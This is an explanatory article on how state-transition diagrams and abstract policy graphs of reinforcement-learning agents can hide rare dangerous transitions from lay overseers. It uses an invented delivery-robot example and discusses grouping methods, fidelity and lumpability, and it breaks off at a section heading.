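# What lay overseers can and cannot learn from state-transition diagrams of reinforcement-learning policies

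## Policies, diagrams and what it means to understand an agent

A state-transition diagram of a reinforcement-learning policy shows how a trained machine behaves. Boxes stand for situations the machine may be in, and arrows run from each box to the ones that can follow it, often labelled with probabilities. The machine's decision rule is usually a neural network, and a person cannot tell what the machine will do next by looking at the network's many numerical settings. A diagram with a dozen boxes is far more approachable, and some researchers have proposed that people without technical training use such diagrams to judge a machine before relying on it. Whether those people form correct expectations depends on what the diagram leaves out and how they read it.

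### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the usual description, which has four parts. A state is the set of facts that describe the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position, its speed and the weather. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward is a number the agent receives after a step, high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. Together they form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action,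 not on how the agent got there.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one picks at random with fixed odds. Training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward over time. Along the way the agent generally also learns an estimate of a value function, which is the total reward to expect from a given state onward if the agent keeps to its policy:

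V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over chance outcomes, r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ is the reward for the step after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The function Q(s, a) gives this expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

An invented example illustrates these terms. A delivery robot reaches a kerb and has to cross the road. There is ice on 1% of its visits. Crossing on ice leads to a collision with probability 0.2, and every other crossing is safe. A collision loses the robot 40 points, and nothing else changes its score. The robot has two actions, cross and wait, and its policy is to cross whether or not there is ice.

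A visit has five possible states: approaching the kerb, standing at a dry kerb, standing at an icy kerb, safe on the far side, and in a collision. The last two end the visit. With γ set to 1, the value of standing at the icy kerb under this policy is 0.2 × (−40), or −8 points, and the value of standing at the dry kerb is zero. During the approach, before anyone knows whether there is ice, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8, or 0.08 points a visit. An engineer who looked only at the average score would hardly notice it.

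### From a decision problem to a chain

While the choice of action is still open, a decision process is awkward to draw, because every state needs a separate fan of arrows for every action. Fixing the policy removes the choice. In each state only the action that the policy selects remains, and the probability of moving from state s to state s′ becomes

P(s, s′) = p(s′ | s, π(s)),

where p is the transition function and π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s. What remains is a Markov chain: a set of states with one set of outgoing probabilities for each, adding up to 1. At the kerb, all the arrows for waiting disappear. From the approach, the robot reaches the dry kerb with probability 0.99 and the icy kerb with probability 0.01. From the dry kerb it reaches the far side with certainty, and from the icy kerb it reaches the far side with probability 0.8 and a collision with probability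 0.2. Five boxes and five arrows hold the robot's whole conduct at the kerb.

In *COOL-MC*, which presents a software tool for checking policies in this way, Gross (2026) states that the resulting chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour: the states the agent visits, the steps it takes and the probability of every outcome. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) calls two policies with identical chains "observationally indistinguishable". So even a perfect chain contains no information about why an agent behaves as it does. One robot might cross on ice because its network ignores the ice sensor, and another because its training penalised delay too heavily, but their diagrams would be the same.

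The chain depends on the environment as well as the policy. The 1% and the 0.2 in the example describe the weather and the road, and somebody has to supply them. If the winter turns out harsher than the modeller assumed, the diagram will understate the danger even though every action in it is right. Gross gives a similar warning about the bridge-maintenance policy used as the test case in *COOL-MC*, because its failure probabilities rest on artificially constructed deterioration rates.

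### Why the full chain needs grouping

That bridge problem shows how quickly a chain becomes too large to draw. An agent maintains three bridges for 20 years and divides a shared budget between them. Each bridge has a condition grade from 0 to 9. The full decision process has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. Fixing the trained policy makes it much smaller, because many states become unreachable and each remaining state keeps the transitions of one action instead of up to 63. The chain that Gross built to compute the risk of a bridge failure still has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, or about eight transitions per state.

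A computer can search such an object exhaustively, but people struggle with much smaller ones. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 participants to find the shortest path between two highlighted points in 42 network drawings of 25 to 175 points. On drawings with 50 or more points and six links per point, participants failed to answer correctly in more than half of the trials. With only two links per point, the same happened above 100 points. Signs of mental effort, including brain activity and pupil size, rose with difficulty up to a threshold and then fell, probably because people had given up. All 22 had a background in computer science and already knew this kind of drawing. Tracing a path is only one use of a diagram, but it is close to the safety task of checking whether the agent can get from its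 current state to a harmful one, and by what route. The bridge chain has more than 150 times as many states as the largest drawing had points.

The remedy is to draw fewer boxes, each standing for many states. The exact situations are called grounded states, and a group of them drawn as one box is called an abstract state. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name "abstract policy graph" for a chain of abstract states that summarises a policy; "policy diagram" is a plainer name for the same thing. It is one kind of policy summary; others include video clips and written descriptions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, argues that grouping reduces the reader's effort, because a person has to understand only what makes two states count as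 similar and how the summary model works, instead of every individual state. Methods for building these diagrams differ mainly in their criteria for treating two states as alike.

Grouping has a price, which the kerb example makes visible. Since the robot does the same thing at a dry kerb and at an icy one, it seems natural to merge the two into a single box, "at the kerb". The arrow from that box to a collision then needs one probability, and the obvious choice is the average over visits:

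0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

The figure of one collision in 500 crossings is correct for a crossing picked at random, but it does not match the risk on any actual crossing, which is zero on a dry day and one in five on an icy one. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that in their own graphs, the number on an arrow is no longer exact for any given state in a box once the states grouped there differ. The arrow to the collision is an example of a rare dangerous transition, a step to a harmful state that seldom occurs in normal operation.

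### Who has to read the diagram

A lay overseer is someone without training in machine learning who must judge or supervise an agent. Examples include the manager of a depot that sends out delivery robots and the infrastructure managers Gross has in mind, who know a great deal about bridges but may know nothing about neural networks. Topin and Veloso wrote for a "human supervisor" who has to decide whether to trust a system. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, include the general public. They argue that how a self-driving car ought to drive is partly a moral question, so the public should help settle it and will need pictures of agent behaviour that require little technical knowledge.

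Overseers must decide whether to approve an agent before it goes into service. While it runs, they must decide when to watch it more closely and whether to stop it, perhaps within seconds. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separate debugging, which developers and researchers do before deployment or after an accident, from work alongside a running agent, in which they include oversight. They warn that an explanation that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an end user trust the agent to the right degree.

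The EU AI Act's human-oversight rule, *Article 14* (European Commission text), requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

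### Four tests of understanding

"Understanding" an agent can mean several things, and researchers have to test it with a task that has right and wrong answers. Four tasks recur in research on policy summaries: recognising an agent, predicting its next action, predicting its behaviour over a long run, and spotting a fault. Researchers often treat success at one task as evidence of success at another, although a person can pass one and fail another.

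In a recognition test, people match a summary to an agent or to the goal it pursues. Takagi and colleagues showed nine participants from computer science, none of them an expert in reinforcement learning, an animation of an agent playing an Atari video game and asked them to pick the matching trajectory from six. The researchers describe the score as a measure of how correctly people "generalize an agent's policy". That description seems too generous, because a person can match an animation to a picture by finding the same scenes in the same order, without forming any expectation about a scene that appears in neither. In the kerb example, a robot that always crosses looks exactly like one that waits for ice to clear, except on the one visit in a hundred when there is ice. A person could therefore learn to tell either robot from a dozen clumsier ones without learning what it does on ice.

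Next-action prediction tests whether a person can predict what the agent will do in a given state. Gyevnar and Towers consider it easy to run and mark but of little value over long horizons, since an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. Researchers also apply the measure to the summary itself, defining its fidelity as the share of the agent's actions that it predicts correctly. A high score can mean little. In the kerb example, the agent crosses on every visit, so a reader who has never heard of the ice scores 100% by answering "it crosses", and a one-line summary that says the same has perfect fidelity.

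*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can know an agent's next action without recognising its goal. The experiment used agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, staying alive and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred online participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and chose its goal from the four, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the explanation was a sentence stating the agent's next action, 28.7% of the answers were right. That sentence contained the answer to a next-action test, but it helped participants very little in identifying the goal. With a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, 53.0% of the answers were right. Participants were often badly overconfident, and with the next-action sentence their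 accuracy fell as their confidence rose, which is a reason to test people's understanding rather than rely on their own reports of it.

Predicting a long run means estimating what will happen over many steps or many visits. Gross's chain, for example, gives a 3.55% probability that some bridge fails over 20 years, and an 11.9% probability that some bridge at least reaches a critical condition. No single arrow shows either number. A computer calculates them by combining all the paths through the chain, and a person with only the diagram would have to estimate them in a similar way. The calculation for the robot is shorter. If visits are independent, the probability of at least one collision in 100 visits is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. A manager who has to approve the robot for a winter's deliveries needs this figure much more than the 0.002 probability of a collision on each visit.

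To spot a fault, a person must compare what the agent does with what it ought to do, and no chain contains that standard. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that detecting an AI system's errors is a distinct task from predicting its behaviour. The paper's own experiment tested only prediction, by asking 1,250 people which of two posts a social-media ranking algorithm would place higher. A person can have either ability without the other. Someone who doesn't know how badly the robot's wheels grip may correctly predict that it will cross on ice and see nothing wrong with that. A passer-by who could not have predicted the robot's route may still recognise the mistake on seeing it roll onto the ice.

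Gyevnar and Towers describe another task, close to fault-finding, in which people say what change in a situation would make the agent act differently. Ice should change what the delivery robot does, but it doesn't. A reader can discover this only from a diagram that gives the icy kerb its own box.

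## How a policy is turned into a diagram

The usual way to build a diagram is to record the agent in action, sort the recorded states into groups, count how often the agent moves from one group to another, and label each group with words or pictures so that people can recognise it. A rare event, such as encountering an icy kerb, may not get its own box because it can be lost at any of these stages. The recording may miss it, the sorting may merge it with ordinary cases, the counting may average it away, and the label may omit it.

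### Splitting states by expected score

Topin and Veloso's program starts from a large set of recorded steps. Each record holds the state, the agent's action, the next state, the reward, and whether the run ended there. Engineers can reuse records from training, when the agent was still trying out different actions, because the program discards every step on which the finished policy would act differently. Each state must be a list of yes-or-no features, such as "ice" or "at the kerb", so someone must first convert a temperature or a distance into that form.

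Recorded visits are first sorted by action, so no box mixes two actions. If a robot waits whenever there is ice, even one recorded icy visit goes into the "wait" group and appears in the diagram, which reveals the robot's caution. The robot in the kerb example crosses on ice just as it does on dry ground, so its icy visits go into the "cross" group with all the others, and sorting by action hides its carelessness.

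Next, the program searches each action group for features that affect the agent's prospects, as measured by the value function. It computes an importance for every feature:

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of the group's records in which the feature is absent, and p₁ is the share in which it is present. The average values of the states in those two sets are q₀ and q₁. The sign of the result is ignored. The program finds the group and feature with the highest importance, splits the group by that feature, recalculates, and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold, ε. Topin and Veloso reason that states with similar values lead to similar results, so the agent probably treats them alike.

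The groups that remain become boxes. The number on an arrow from one box to another is the share of the records in the first box that lead to the second. Each box has a description listing the feature values the program used to split it off.

Topin and Veloso tested the program in an artificial production task, where an agent makes an item from other items, some of which need parts of their own. The number of boxes grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of possible states grew exponentially, to more than a billion. The program correctly identified whether a feature was important in a given state more than 93% of the time with records from only 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with records from 80%. The test did little to test rare conditions, because each run began in a state picked at random from all the unfinished ones, so every item other than the final product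 was present in half of the possible starting states.

### What the threshold does to the ice

Topin and Veloso do not discuss a hazard as rare as the ice, but their formula is easy to apply to the invented robot. Take all the records in which it stands at the kerb and crosses. The average value is 0 without ice and −8 with ice, a gap of 8 points. Ice is present in 1% of the records. Its importance is therefore

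8 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.8.

With ε = 1, the threshold in Topin and Veloso's experiments, the program makes no split, so the icy kerb and the dry kerb share a box. The arrow from that box to a collision is labelled with their average probability, 0.002.

Topin and Veloso recommend setting ε to the smallest difference in expected score between the agent's best and second-best actions, which is 1 in their test world. They argue that once no importance exceeds ε, changing any single feature should not change the value by more than ε. But at the kerb, a change from dry to icy lowers the value by 8 points. Their argument omits the square-root factor, which is never more than 0.5 and shrinks as a feature becomes rarer, so a box can hide larger differences in value for rarer features. With ε = 1, the hidden difference can be 2 points for a feature present in half the records, about 10 points for one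 present in 1 record in 100, and about 32 points for one present in 1 in 1,000.

The rule also causes trouble when actions tie. In the kerb example, waiting carries no penalty, so crossing and waiting are equally good on dry ground and the rule sets the threshold ε to zero. The program would then split on every feature that affects value, however slightly. That would keep the icy box, but in a realistic problem it could produce a diagram too large to read. Ties are common enough that engineers will often have to pick ε by hand.

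Small changes to the example reverse the outcome. If there were ice on 2% of visits, its importance would be 1.12 and it would get its own box. It would also get its own box if the penalty for a collision were 51 points instead of 40. So whether the overseer sees the danger depends on the local weather and on a penalty that an engineer may have chosen only to make training work.

An engineer who suspects trouble can arrange for half of the recorded visits to be on ice. The importance then rises to 4 and the program separates the two kerbs, although the arrow from the approach to the icy kerb will show 50% unless someone corrects it. Comparing the gap with ε, without the square root, would also keep the icy box, but averages from a few records are unreliable, so the diagram would gain boxes for rare features that make no difference.

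The merged box's description does not mention ice. Topin and Veloso take such an omission to mean that, given the features listed, the agent is "oblivious" to the missing one. This is correct for the robot's choice of action, but a manager could easily conclude that ice is unimportant.

This assumes that the robot has learned how much ice reduces its reward. The values in the formula are usually the agent's own estimates from experience. A robot trained only in summer may value the icy kerb at zero, like the dry one. The gap between them is then zero, so no positive threshold will separate them, even if there is ice every day. Hazards missing from the agent's training are therefore especially likely to be missing from its diagram.

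### Grouping by density and limiting the size

Another method, Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, is meant to produce small diagrams that people without technical training can read. The program records at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022, *CAPS*). The robot takes two steps per visit, one up to the kerb and one across, so 500 steps would cover 250 visits. On average, two or three of those visits would be icy, and there would probably be no collisions.

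To sort the records, the program scatters artificial points evenly through the space of possible states. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts, to separate the real points from the artificial ones. Regions where most points are real become groups. Two or three icy points might not stand out enough from the artificial ones for the tree to make a cut around them. But McCalmon and colleagues also sort by the agent's action and its value estimate, and a value of −8 would set the icy points apart if the robot had learned it. A tree with enough branches could then contain an icy group.

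The next step is to decide how far down the tree to go, since each further level means more boxes. The program picks the level with the lowest total of three quantities:

value error + average entropy + α × number of boxes

To compute the value error, the program compares the average value of the states in each box with the value predicted by following the box's arrows one step, then averages the squared differences over the boxes. Entropy measures how mixed the actions in a box are, and is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. The constant α sets the penalty for size.

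In the kerb example, this score favours putting dry and icy kerbs in the same box. Suppose the collision box has a value of −40, since the formula has no separate term for the reward on a step. If dry and icy kerbs share a box, the average value of its states is 0.01 × (−8) = −0.08. Following the arrows gives 0.002 × (−40) = −0.08, so the error is zero. With separate boxes the errors are also zero, because the icy box has a value of −8 and following its arrows gives 0.2 × (−40) = −8. Entropy is zero in both diagrams because the robot always crosses. Only the size penalty differs, and it makes the diagram with the separate icy box score worse for any positive α. Real samples would add some noise, but the problem comes from the score itself, which compares averages that can match exactly even when merging the boxes hides the danger.

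*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the method, plots these quantities against the number of boxes. Both kinds of error fall as the diagram grows, and the program stops adding boxes when the gain in accuracy no longer justifies them. Users can ask for a more detailed diagram. A manager who already worries about ice might do so, but nothing in the small diagram would prompt anyone else to.

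### Labels and warning marks

McCalmon and colleagues label the boxes with short statements that they ask users to supply, such as "the car is moving fast". Each statement must be true or false of any state. The program attaches a statement to a box if it is true of more than a threshold share, β, of the box's states. In the merged kerb box, "there is ice" is true of 1% of states, so the program leaves it out if β is above 0.01.

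An earlier method by Hayes and Shah included a statement only if it held in every state of a group, and it produced no description for one group in McCalmon and colleagues' comparison. With the looser threshold, nearly every box gets a readable label, but the label describes the typical state, so a uniform box and a box with a few exceptions can have labels that look alike.

The diagrams mark in red, as "critical", the boxes where the agent is most decisive, meaning the 10% with the lowest average entropy in the agent's choices. For an agent that gives no probabilities, the program uses the difference in expected score between its best and worst actions. Neither measure detects danger directly, though a lay overseer might read the red as a danger sign. For example, if a robot on ice crosses half the time and waits half the time, its entropy there is high and the box isn't marked red, even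 though an overseer would want to look at it.

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the diagram, the agent is in a critical state when it is high on the left slope, where it reliably stops accelerating and lets gravity pull it back down. Liu and colleagues give a failure probability of 0% from a box with that position.

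They added that failure probability. A second neural network, trained on about 100,000 recorded states, estimates how likely the agent is to fail from each state, and the program prints the average for each box. Unlike the red marks, this average gives overseers a direct measure of danger. But for the merged kerb box it would again be 0.002, even if the network estimated the risk on ice exactly.

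*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimate of the risk of safety violations, independent of the agent's reward, to the same kind of diagram. This helps when the agent's training gave it no reason to avoid a hazard. The number on each box is still an average over its states, but a further debugging step searches the individual states and flags any where the estimated risk of the agent's action exceeds a set limit. A limit of 0.1 would flag the icy kerb at 0.2 but not the merged box at 0.002. The search uses 500 whole episodes instead of 500 steps, so it is also much more likely to include some ice. Of the methods described so far, this search is the least likely to miss the icy kerb, provided the risk estimate was trained on enough collisions.

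### Pictures instead of words

Takagi and colleagues use the images on the screen instead of written features. They train one network, called an encoder, to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a second network to rebuild the image from that list. Similar images get similar numbers, so a run of the game becomes a path through a space of numbers. The encoder may lose a small but vital detail, such as a patch of ice that covers a few pixels, because leaving it out adds little to the error in the rebuilt image.

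The program then groups points on the path only where enough of them lie close together in both appearance and time. A moment with too few neighbours joins no group and never becomes a box. How long an event lasts therefore matters as much as how often it occurs. If the robot skids for half a second and then lies on its side for a minute, it leaves a few images of the skid and hundreds of nearly identical images of itself on its side. Only the latter get a box, so the reader would see the robot on the road and then on its side, with no picture of the skid between them.

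For each group, the program takes the median of the numbers and turns it back into an image. If a group is 99% dry, its median image shows a dry kerb. One participant in the pilot study said that "many frames were omitted" and that it took a mental leap to connect the pictures to the game.

These diagrams also have no probabilities. Each path comes from a recorded replay of one agent, so the arrows show what happened in that run, not how often it happens. An overseer could not tell from a replay without ice that ice exists, or from a replay with a collision that collisions are rare.

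### Features that somebody has to write down

Many recent policy diagrams use statements like those in McCalmon and colleagues' labels to form the boxes themselves. Two states go into the same box if each statement is either true in both or false in both. There is no threshold to tune, so even one icy visit in a million would get a box, provided that "ice" is on the list of statements and the recording includes that visit. More data would not produce that box if "ice" were missing from the list.

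In an example from driving, *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a car's journey by eleven features, including speed, lane position and whether there is a pedestrian ahead. None describes the weather or the road surface, although the paper studies the influence of weather separately. The colour of traffic lights is also missing because the public dataset does not record it, so the method treats every light as red. The 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each total little more than four and a half hours of driving, so they can include few rare events.

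Montese and colleagues also define unsafe behaviours in advance, such as driving at medium or high speed towards pedestrians without braking. For each box, the program adds up the probabilities of all the paths from it to the behaviour. An overseer can then see how likely the car is to do this from any starting point, even if no single arrow makes the danger obvious. But someone still has to think of the danger first and include the features needed to describe it.

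Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, found by accident that the statements used to build their diagrams missed part of what the agents had learned. The agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the diagrams used ten statements from earlier work about whether the pole was falling, recovering or upright. To check a diagram, the researchers let it control the cart, using the agent's most frequent action in each box. The pole kept falling. The agents had learned to hold it at a stable lean while the cart moved, and no combination of the ten statements captured that. Adding two statements fixed the problem. The researchers conclude that human review of the explanations might not be enough, since the original ones had seemed reasonable.

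Some possible states never occurred while the program was recording. If a user asks about one of these, the program answers from the most similar state it has. For example, if a robot was recorded only in dry weather, the program would use a dry kerb to answer a question about an icy one. The answer, "it crosses", would be right, but the user would not learn that the program had no recordings of the robot at an icy kerb.

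At the other extreme, some programs merge only states that match exactly. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) and *RewardFlow* (2026) describe such graphs, which help decide during training which of an agent's steps deserve credit for a success. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* keeps every visited state, including the ends of failed runs, so a rare event stays in the graph even if it occurred only once. The graph also grows with every new state, which is a problem for a lay overseer, though not for a computer. *RewardFlow* leaves out actions that the environment treats as invalid, which makes sense for assigning credit, but an overseer may well want to know what an agent tried and failed to do.

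Even when a diagram includes every box, its presentation can also make a rare event easy to miss. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses as a baseline a set of policy diagrams, one per agent, shown side by side with each agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. For the delivery robot, the highlighted route would run from the approach through the dry kerb to the far side. This would draw the reader's attention away from the other two of the five boxes, which matter most for safety.

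### Why fidelity hardly registers a rare case

Researchers usually justify a diagram by reporting its fidelity. McCalmon and colleagues run the agent for about 2,000 steps and count how often the diagram gives the action the agent takes. They repeat this for ten diagrams from each method and average the results. By this measure, their small diagrams equal or beat those of two earlier methods in most of the test problems.

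Fidelity is an average over the situations the agent happens to meet, so each situation counts in proportion to its frequency. For decisions at the kerb,

fidelity = 0.99 × (accuracy on dry visits) + 0.01 × (accuracy on icy visits).

A hypothetical robot crosses at a kerb when the ground is dry and waits when it is icy, and 1% of its visits are icy. One diagram has a single box for the kerb and predicts that the robot always crosses. It is wrong on every icy visit, but its fidelity is 99%. A second diagram is right on every icy visit but wrong on 2% of dry ones, perhaps because it predicts an unnecessary pause, so its fidelity is 98%. A researcher choosing by fidelity would pick the first diagram. Reporting accuracy on icy visits separately would expose the problem, because the first diagram would score 0% and the second 100%.

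Fidelity also measures only actions, not their consequences. Climent and colleagues tested the consequences too, by letting their diagrams control the agent's task. With twelve statements, the diagrams kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the original agents. However, runs controlled by a diagram failed noticeably more often between about the 25th and the 50th step. The researchers attribute this to the simplified states, which make it harder to recover when the pole is far from the centre. Such situations are uncommon, but they are the ones in which a wrong action brings the pole down.

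### Training the agent to suit the diagram

Unlike these methods, *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, changes the agent so that a diagram will fit it better. It first trains the agent on grouped states instead of exact ones, then clusters those groups into larger ones in which every state leads to the same action. The resulting diagrams have up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those from the best earlier method, and the agents still earn competitive rewards.

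The approach builds on the observation that larger clusters are associated with higher fidelity. This is plausible, because anyone who can tell which cluster a state belongs to also knows the action. But using larger clusters conflicts with the need to show rare dangers. The careless robot takes the same action on dry and icy ground, so a rule that requires only that states in a cluster share an action allows the dry and icy kerbs to merge without reducing fidelity.

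Training on grouped states has its own risk, because the grouping can remove information the agent needs. Engineers divide a continuous range of states into a finite number of cells and train the network on the cells, a general technique that *Formal verification of probabilistic deep reinforcement learning* (2025) also uses. If dry and icy conditions fall into the same cell, the robot cannot respond to ice, however long it trains. A diagram without an icy box would then accurately describe the robot's policy, so comparing the diagram with the agent would not reveal that the information about ice was lost before training began.

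Cell size also affects performance. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) found that agents trained with finer cells did better at balancing a pole and at Mountain Car, but cell size made almost no difference in controlling a pendulum. The paper suggests starting with coarse cells and refining them until the agent earns as much as one trained in the ordinary way. This check would be a weak safeguard at the kerb, because a robot that waited for the ice to clear would earn on average only 0.08 points more per visit than one that could not detect ice.

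## When a grouped diagram predicts correctly: the formal theory

Fidelity and average reward can both be high even when a diagram does not show the icy kerb, because both weight each situation by how often it occurs. The theory of Markov chains has a stricter test, which compares the states in a box one by one. If a grouping passes, anyone who knows which box the agent is in can predict the next box as well as someone who knows the agent's exact state.

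### The condition for an exact diagram

Kemeny and Snell (1976) call a chain lumpable when, for any two boxes A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. Yao, Cheng and Qin (2011), in *Lecture 9. Lumpability (Metastability) and MNcut*, write this as

Σ P(i, k) = Σ P(j, k), adding over all states k in B,

for every two states i and j in A, where P(i, k) is the probability of moving from state i to state k.

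To prove this, first suppose the diagram predicts exactly, wherever the agent starts. The diagram has only one probability for the arrow from A to B, so the agent must have that probability of moving to B whether it starts in i or in j. Conversely, suppose all the states in A have the same probability of leading to B. An observer can learn something from the agent's history about which of those states it is in, but this doesn't change the prediction.

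The merged kerb box fails the test because the probability of moving to a collision is 0 from the dry kerb and 0.2 from the icy one. The comparison does not depend on how often the kerb is icy, so the gap would still be 0.2 if there were ice on one visit in a million. In Topin and Veloso's importance formula, the same gap shrinks towards zero as ice becomes rarer.

A diagram can also pass the test and be useless. Suppose an engineer merges the two kerbs into one box, and merges the far side and the collision into another called "visit over". Both kerbs always lead to "visit over", so the grouping is lumpable. The diagram correctly predicts the move from the approach to the kerb and then to the end of the visit, but it doesn't show whether the visit ended in a collision. Lumpability guarantees correct predictions only about the boxes in the diagram, so someone has to decide first which outcomes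 need their own boxes.

After that decision, a computer can find the smallest exact diagram by repeated splitting. For the robot, it starts with one box for the collision and one for everything else. Only the icy kerb can lead straight to a collision, so it gets its own box. Of the three remaining states, only the approach can lead to the icy kerb, so it also gets its own box. The dry kerb and the far side can stay together, because from either one the robot is safe for the rest of the visit. The resulting diagram has four boxes, one fewer than the full chain. Most readers would be surprised to find a kerb and the opposite side of the road in the same box.

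States that belong together under this test need not look alike or lie close together. Yao and colleagues describe a walker who steps at random between neighbouring points in a row. Grouping the odd-numbered points and the even-numbered points gives an exact diagram, since every step leads from one group to the other. Cutting the row in half gives an inexact diagram, because a walker next to the cut may cross it on the next step but a walker at the end of the row cannot. Yet the cut in half scores best on a standard clustering measure, which favours groups with few links between them. Programs that group states by appearance or density may therefore produce tidy clusters that predict badly.

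### The same condition when actions are still open

Lumpability applies to a chain, in which the policy has already fixed every action. The corresponding condition for a decision problem is called stochastic bisimulation. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, require that for each action, all states in a box have the same probability of moving to each of the other boxes. Their algorithm starts from any grouping and finds the coarsest refinement that meets this requirement. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) adds that the rewards must match, and gives "model-irrelevance abstraction" as another name for stochastic bisimulation.

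Bisimulation is stricter because it also covers actions that the agent never takes. Suppose a robot always waits at two crossings, one on a quiet lane and one on a motorway. Under its policy, the two crossings may behave identically and share a box. Bisimulation separates them because crossing would have very different results. This matters to an overseer who may override the robot and order it to cross, since a diagram of the policy alone doesn't show what would happen.

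Looser conditions allow merging states that have the same expected scores, or merely the same best action. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the earlier proposals into one framework, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises as five types. These groupings are mainly meant to make learning and planning easier. An agent that only has to pick the best action can ignore any difference that doesn't change its choice. Topin and Veloso point out that someone explaining a finished policy aims instead to describe the transitions it produces. A grouping that preserves all the information needed to choose actions can still hide what happens after them.

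### What an average arrow gets right and wrong

The arrow from the merged kerb box to a collision is labelled 0.002, a hundredth of the true risk on an icy day. The merged diagram is still exact for a user who doesn't know the weather. Kemeny and Snell study a weaker property, in which the merged chain predicts correctly from at least one starting distribution but not from all. This can happen when the mix of states in a box is the same whichever boxes came before it. If every visit begins at the approach and the weather is independent of earlier visits, the kerb box always holds 99% dry and 1% icy cases. The collision risk from that box is then 0.002 for a manager who cannot see the street, but higher for anyone who can see frost on the pavement.

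History can have the same effect as a window. In one of Kemeny and Snell's examples, a process starts in a particular state of a two-state box. Its probability of leaving on the next step is zero if it is still in the box after one step, and 35/48 (about 73%) if it is still there after two, so no single probability on the outgoing arrow can be right both times.

The robot would show a similar pattern if ice tended to persist. Suppose ice present on one crossing is still there on the next with probability 0.9. Collisions happen only on ice, so the risk on the crossing after a collision is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, 90 times the figure on the arrow. A manager who relied on the diagram would send the robot out again when another collision was most likely.

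Topin and Veloso knowingly assume that the next box depends only on the current one. To test the effect of this assumption, they used the diagram to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead in a production task with 15 items. The predictions were consistently correct when the outcome of every action was certain. In two versions with random outcomes, accuracy declined steadily with each further step. Because there was no dramatic drop, they judged the assumption reasonable. That is fair for typical runs, but a mistake about a rare collision would hardly change this measure, and the same is true of fidelity.

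Sampling adds another error, even if the boxes are perfect. Suppose an engineer draws the diagram from a log of 500 crossings. The probability that the log contains no collision is

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In more than a third of such logs, then, the arrow to the collision is missing. The log will almost certainly include some ice, since the probability of 500 dry visits in a row is below 1%. The diagram without a collision arrow will therefore usually show an icy kerb whose only arrow leads safely to the far side. A reader would take this as evidence that the robot copes with ice, although that arrow may be based on only about five icy crossings. Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries uses a limit of 500 recorded steps, which covers 250 visits and raises the probability of missing the collision to 0.61. The engineer needs about 1,500 crossings to have a 95% chance of recording at least one collision.

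Repetition works in the other direction. Over 1,000 crossings, the probability of at least one collision is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A manager who dismisses 0.002 as negligible is therefore approving a robot that will probably hit something within 1,000 crossings. The merged diagram is enough for this calculation. Its average is useful for approving a season's work, though it is misleading on a frosty morning.

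All these figures assume that crossings are independent, meaning that the weather and outcome of one do not change the odds on another. But icy weather comes in spells. As an extreme case, suppose that one winter in a hundred is icy throughout and the other 99 are dry. The average risk per crossing is still 0.002, but the probability of any collision in a winter of 1,000 crossings falls from 86% to about 1%. The icy winter would have about 200 collisions. The probability that a log of 500 crossings from a single winter contains no collision rises from 37% to about 99%. Engineers who want to record rare conditions therefore need logs from many different periods rather than more crossings from the same week.

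### A transmission with eight states

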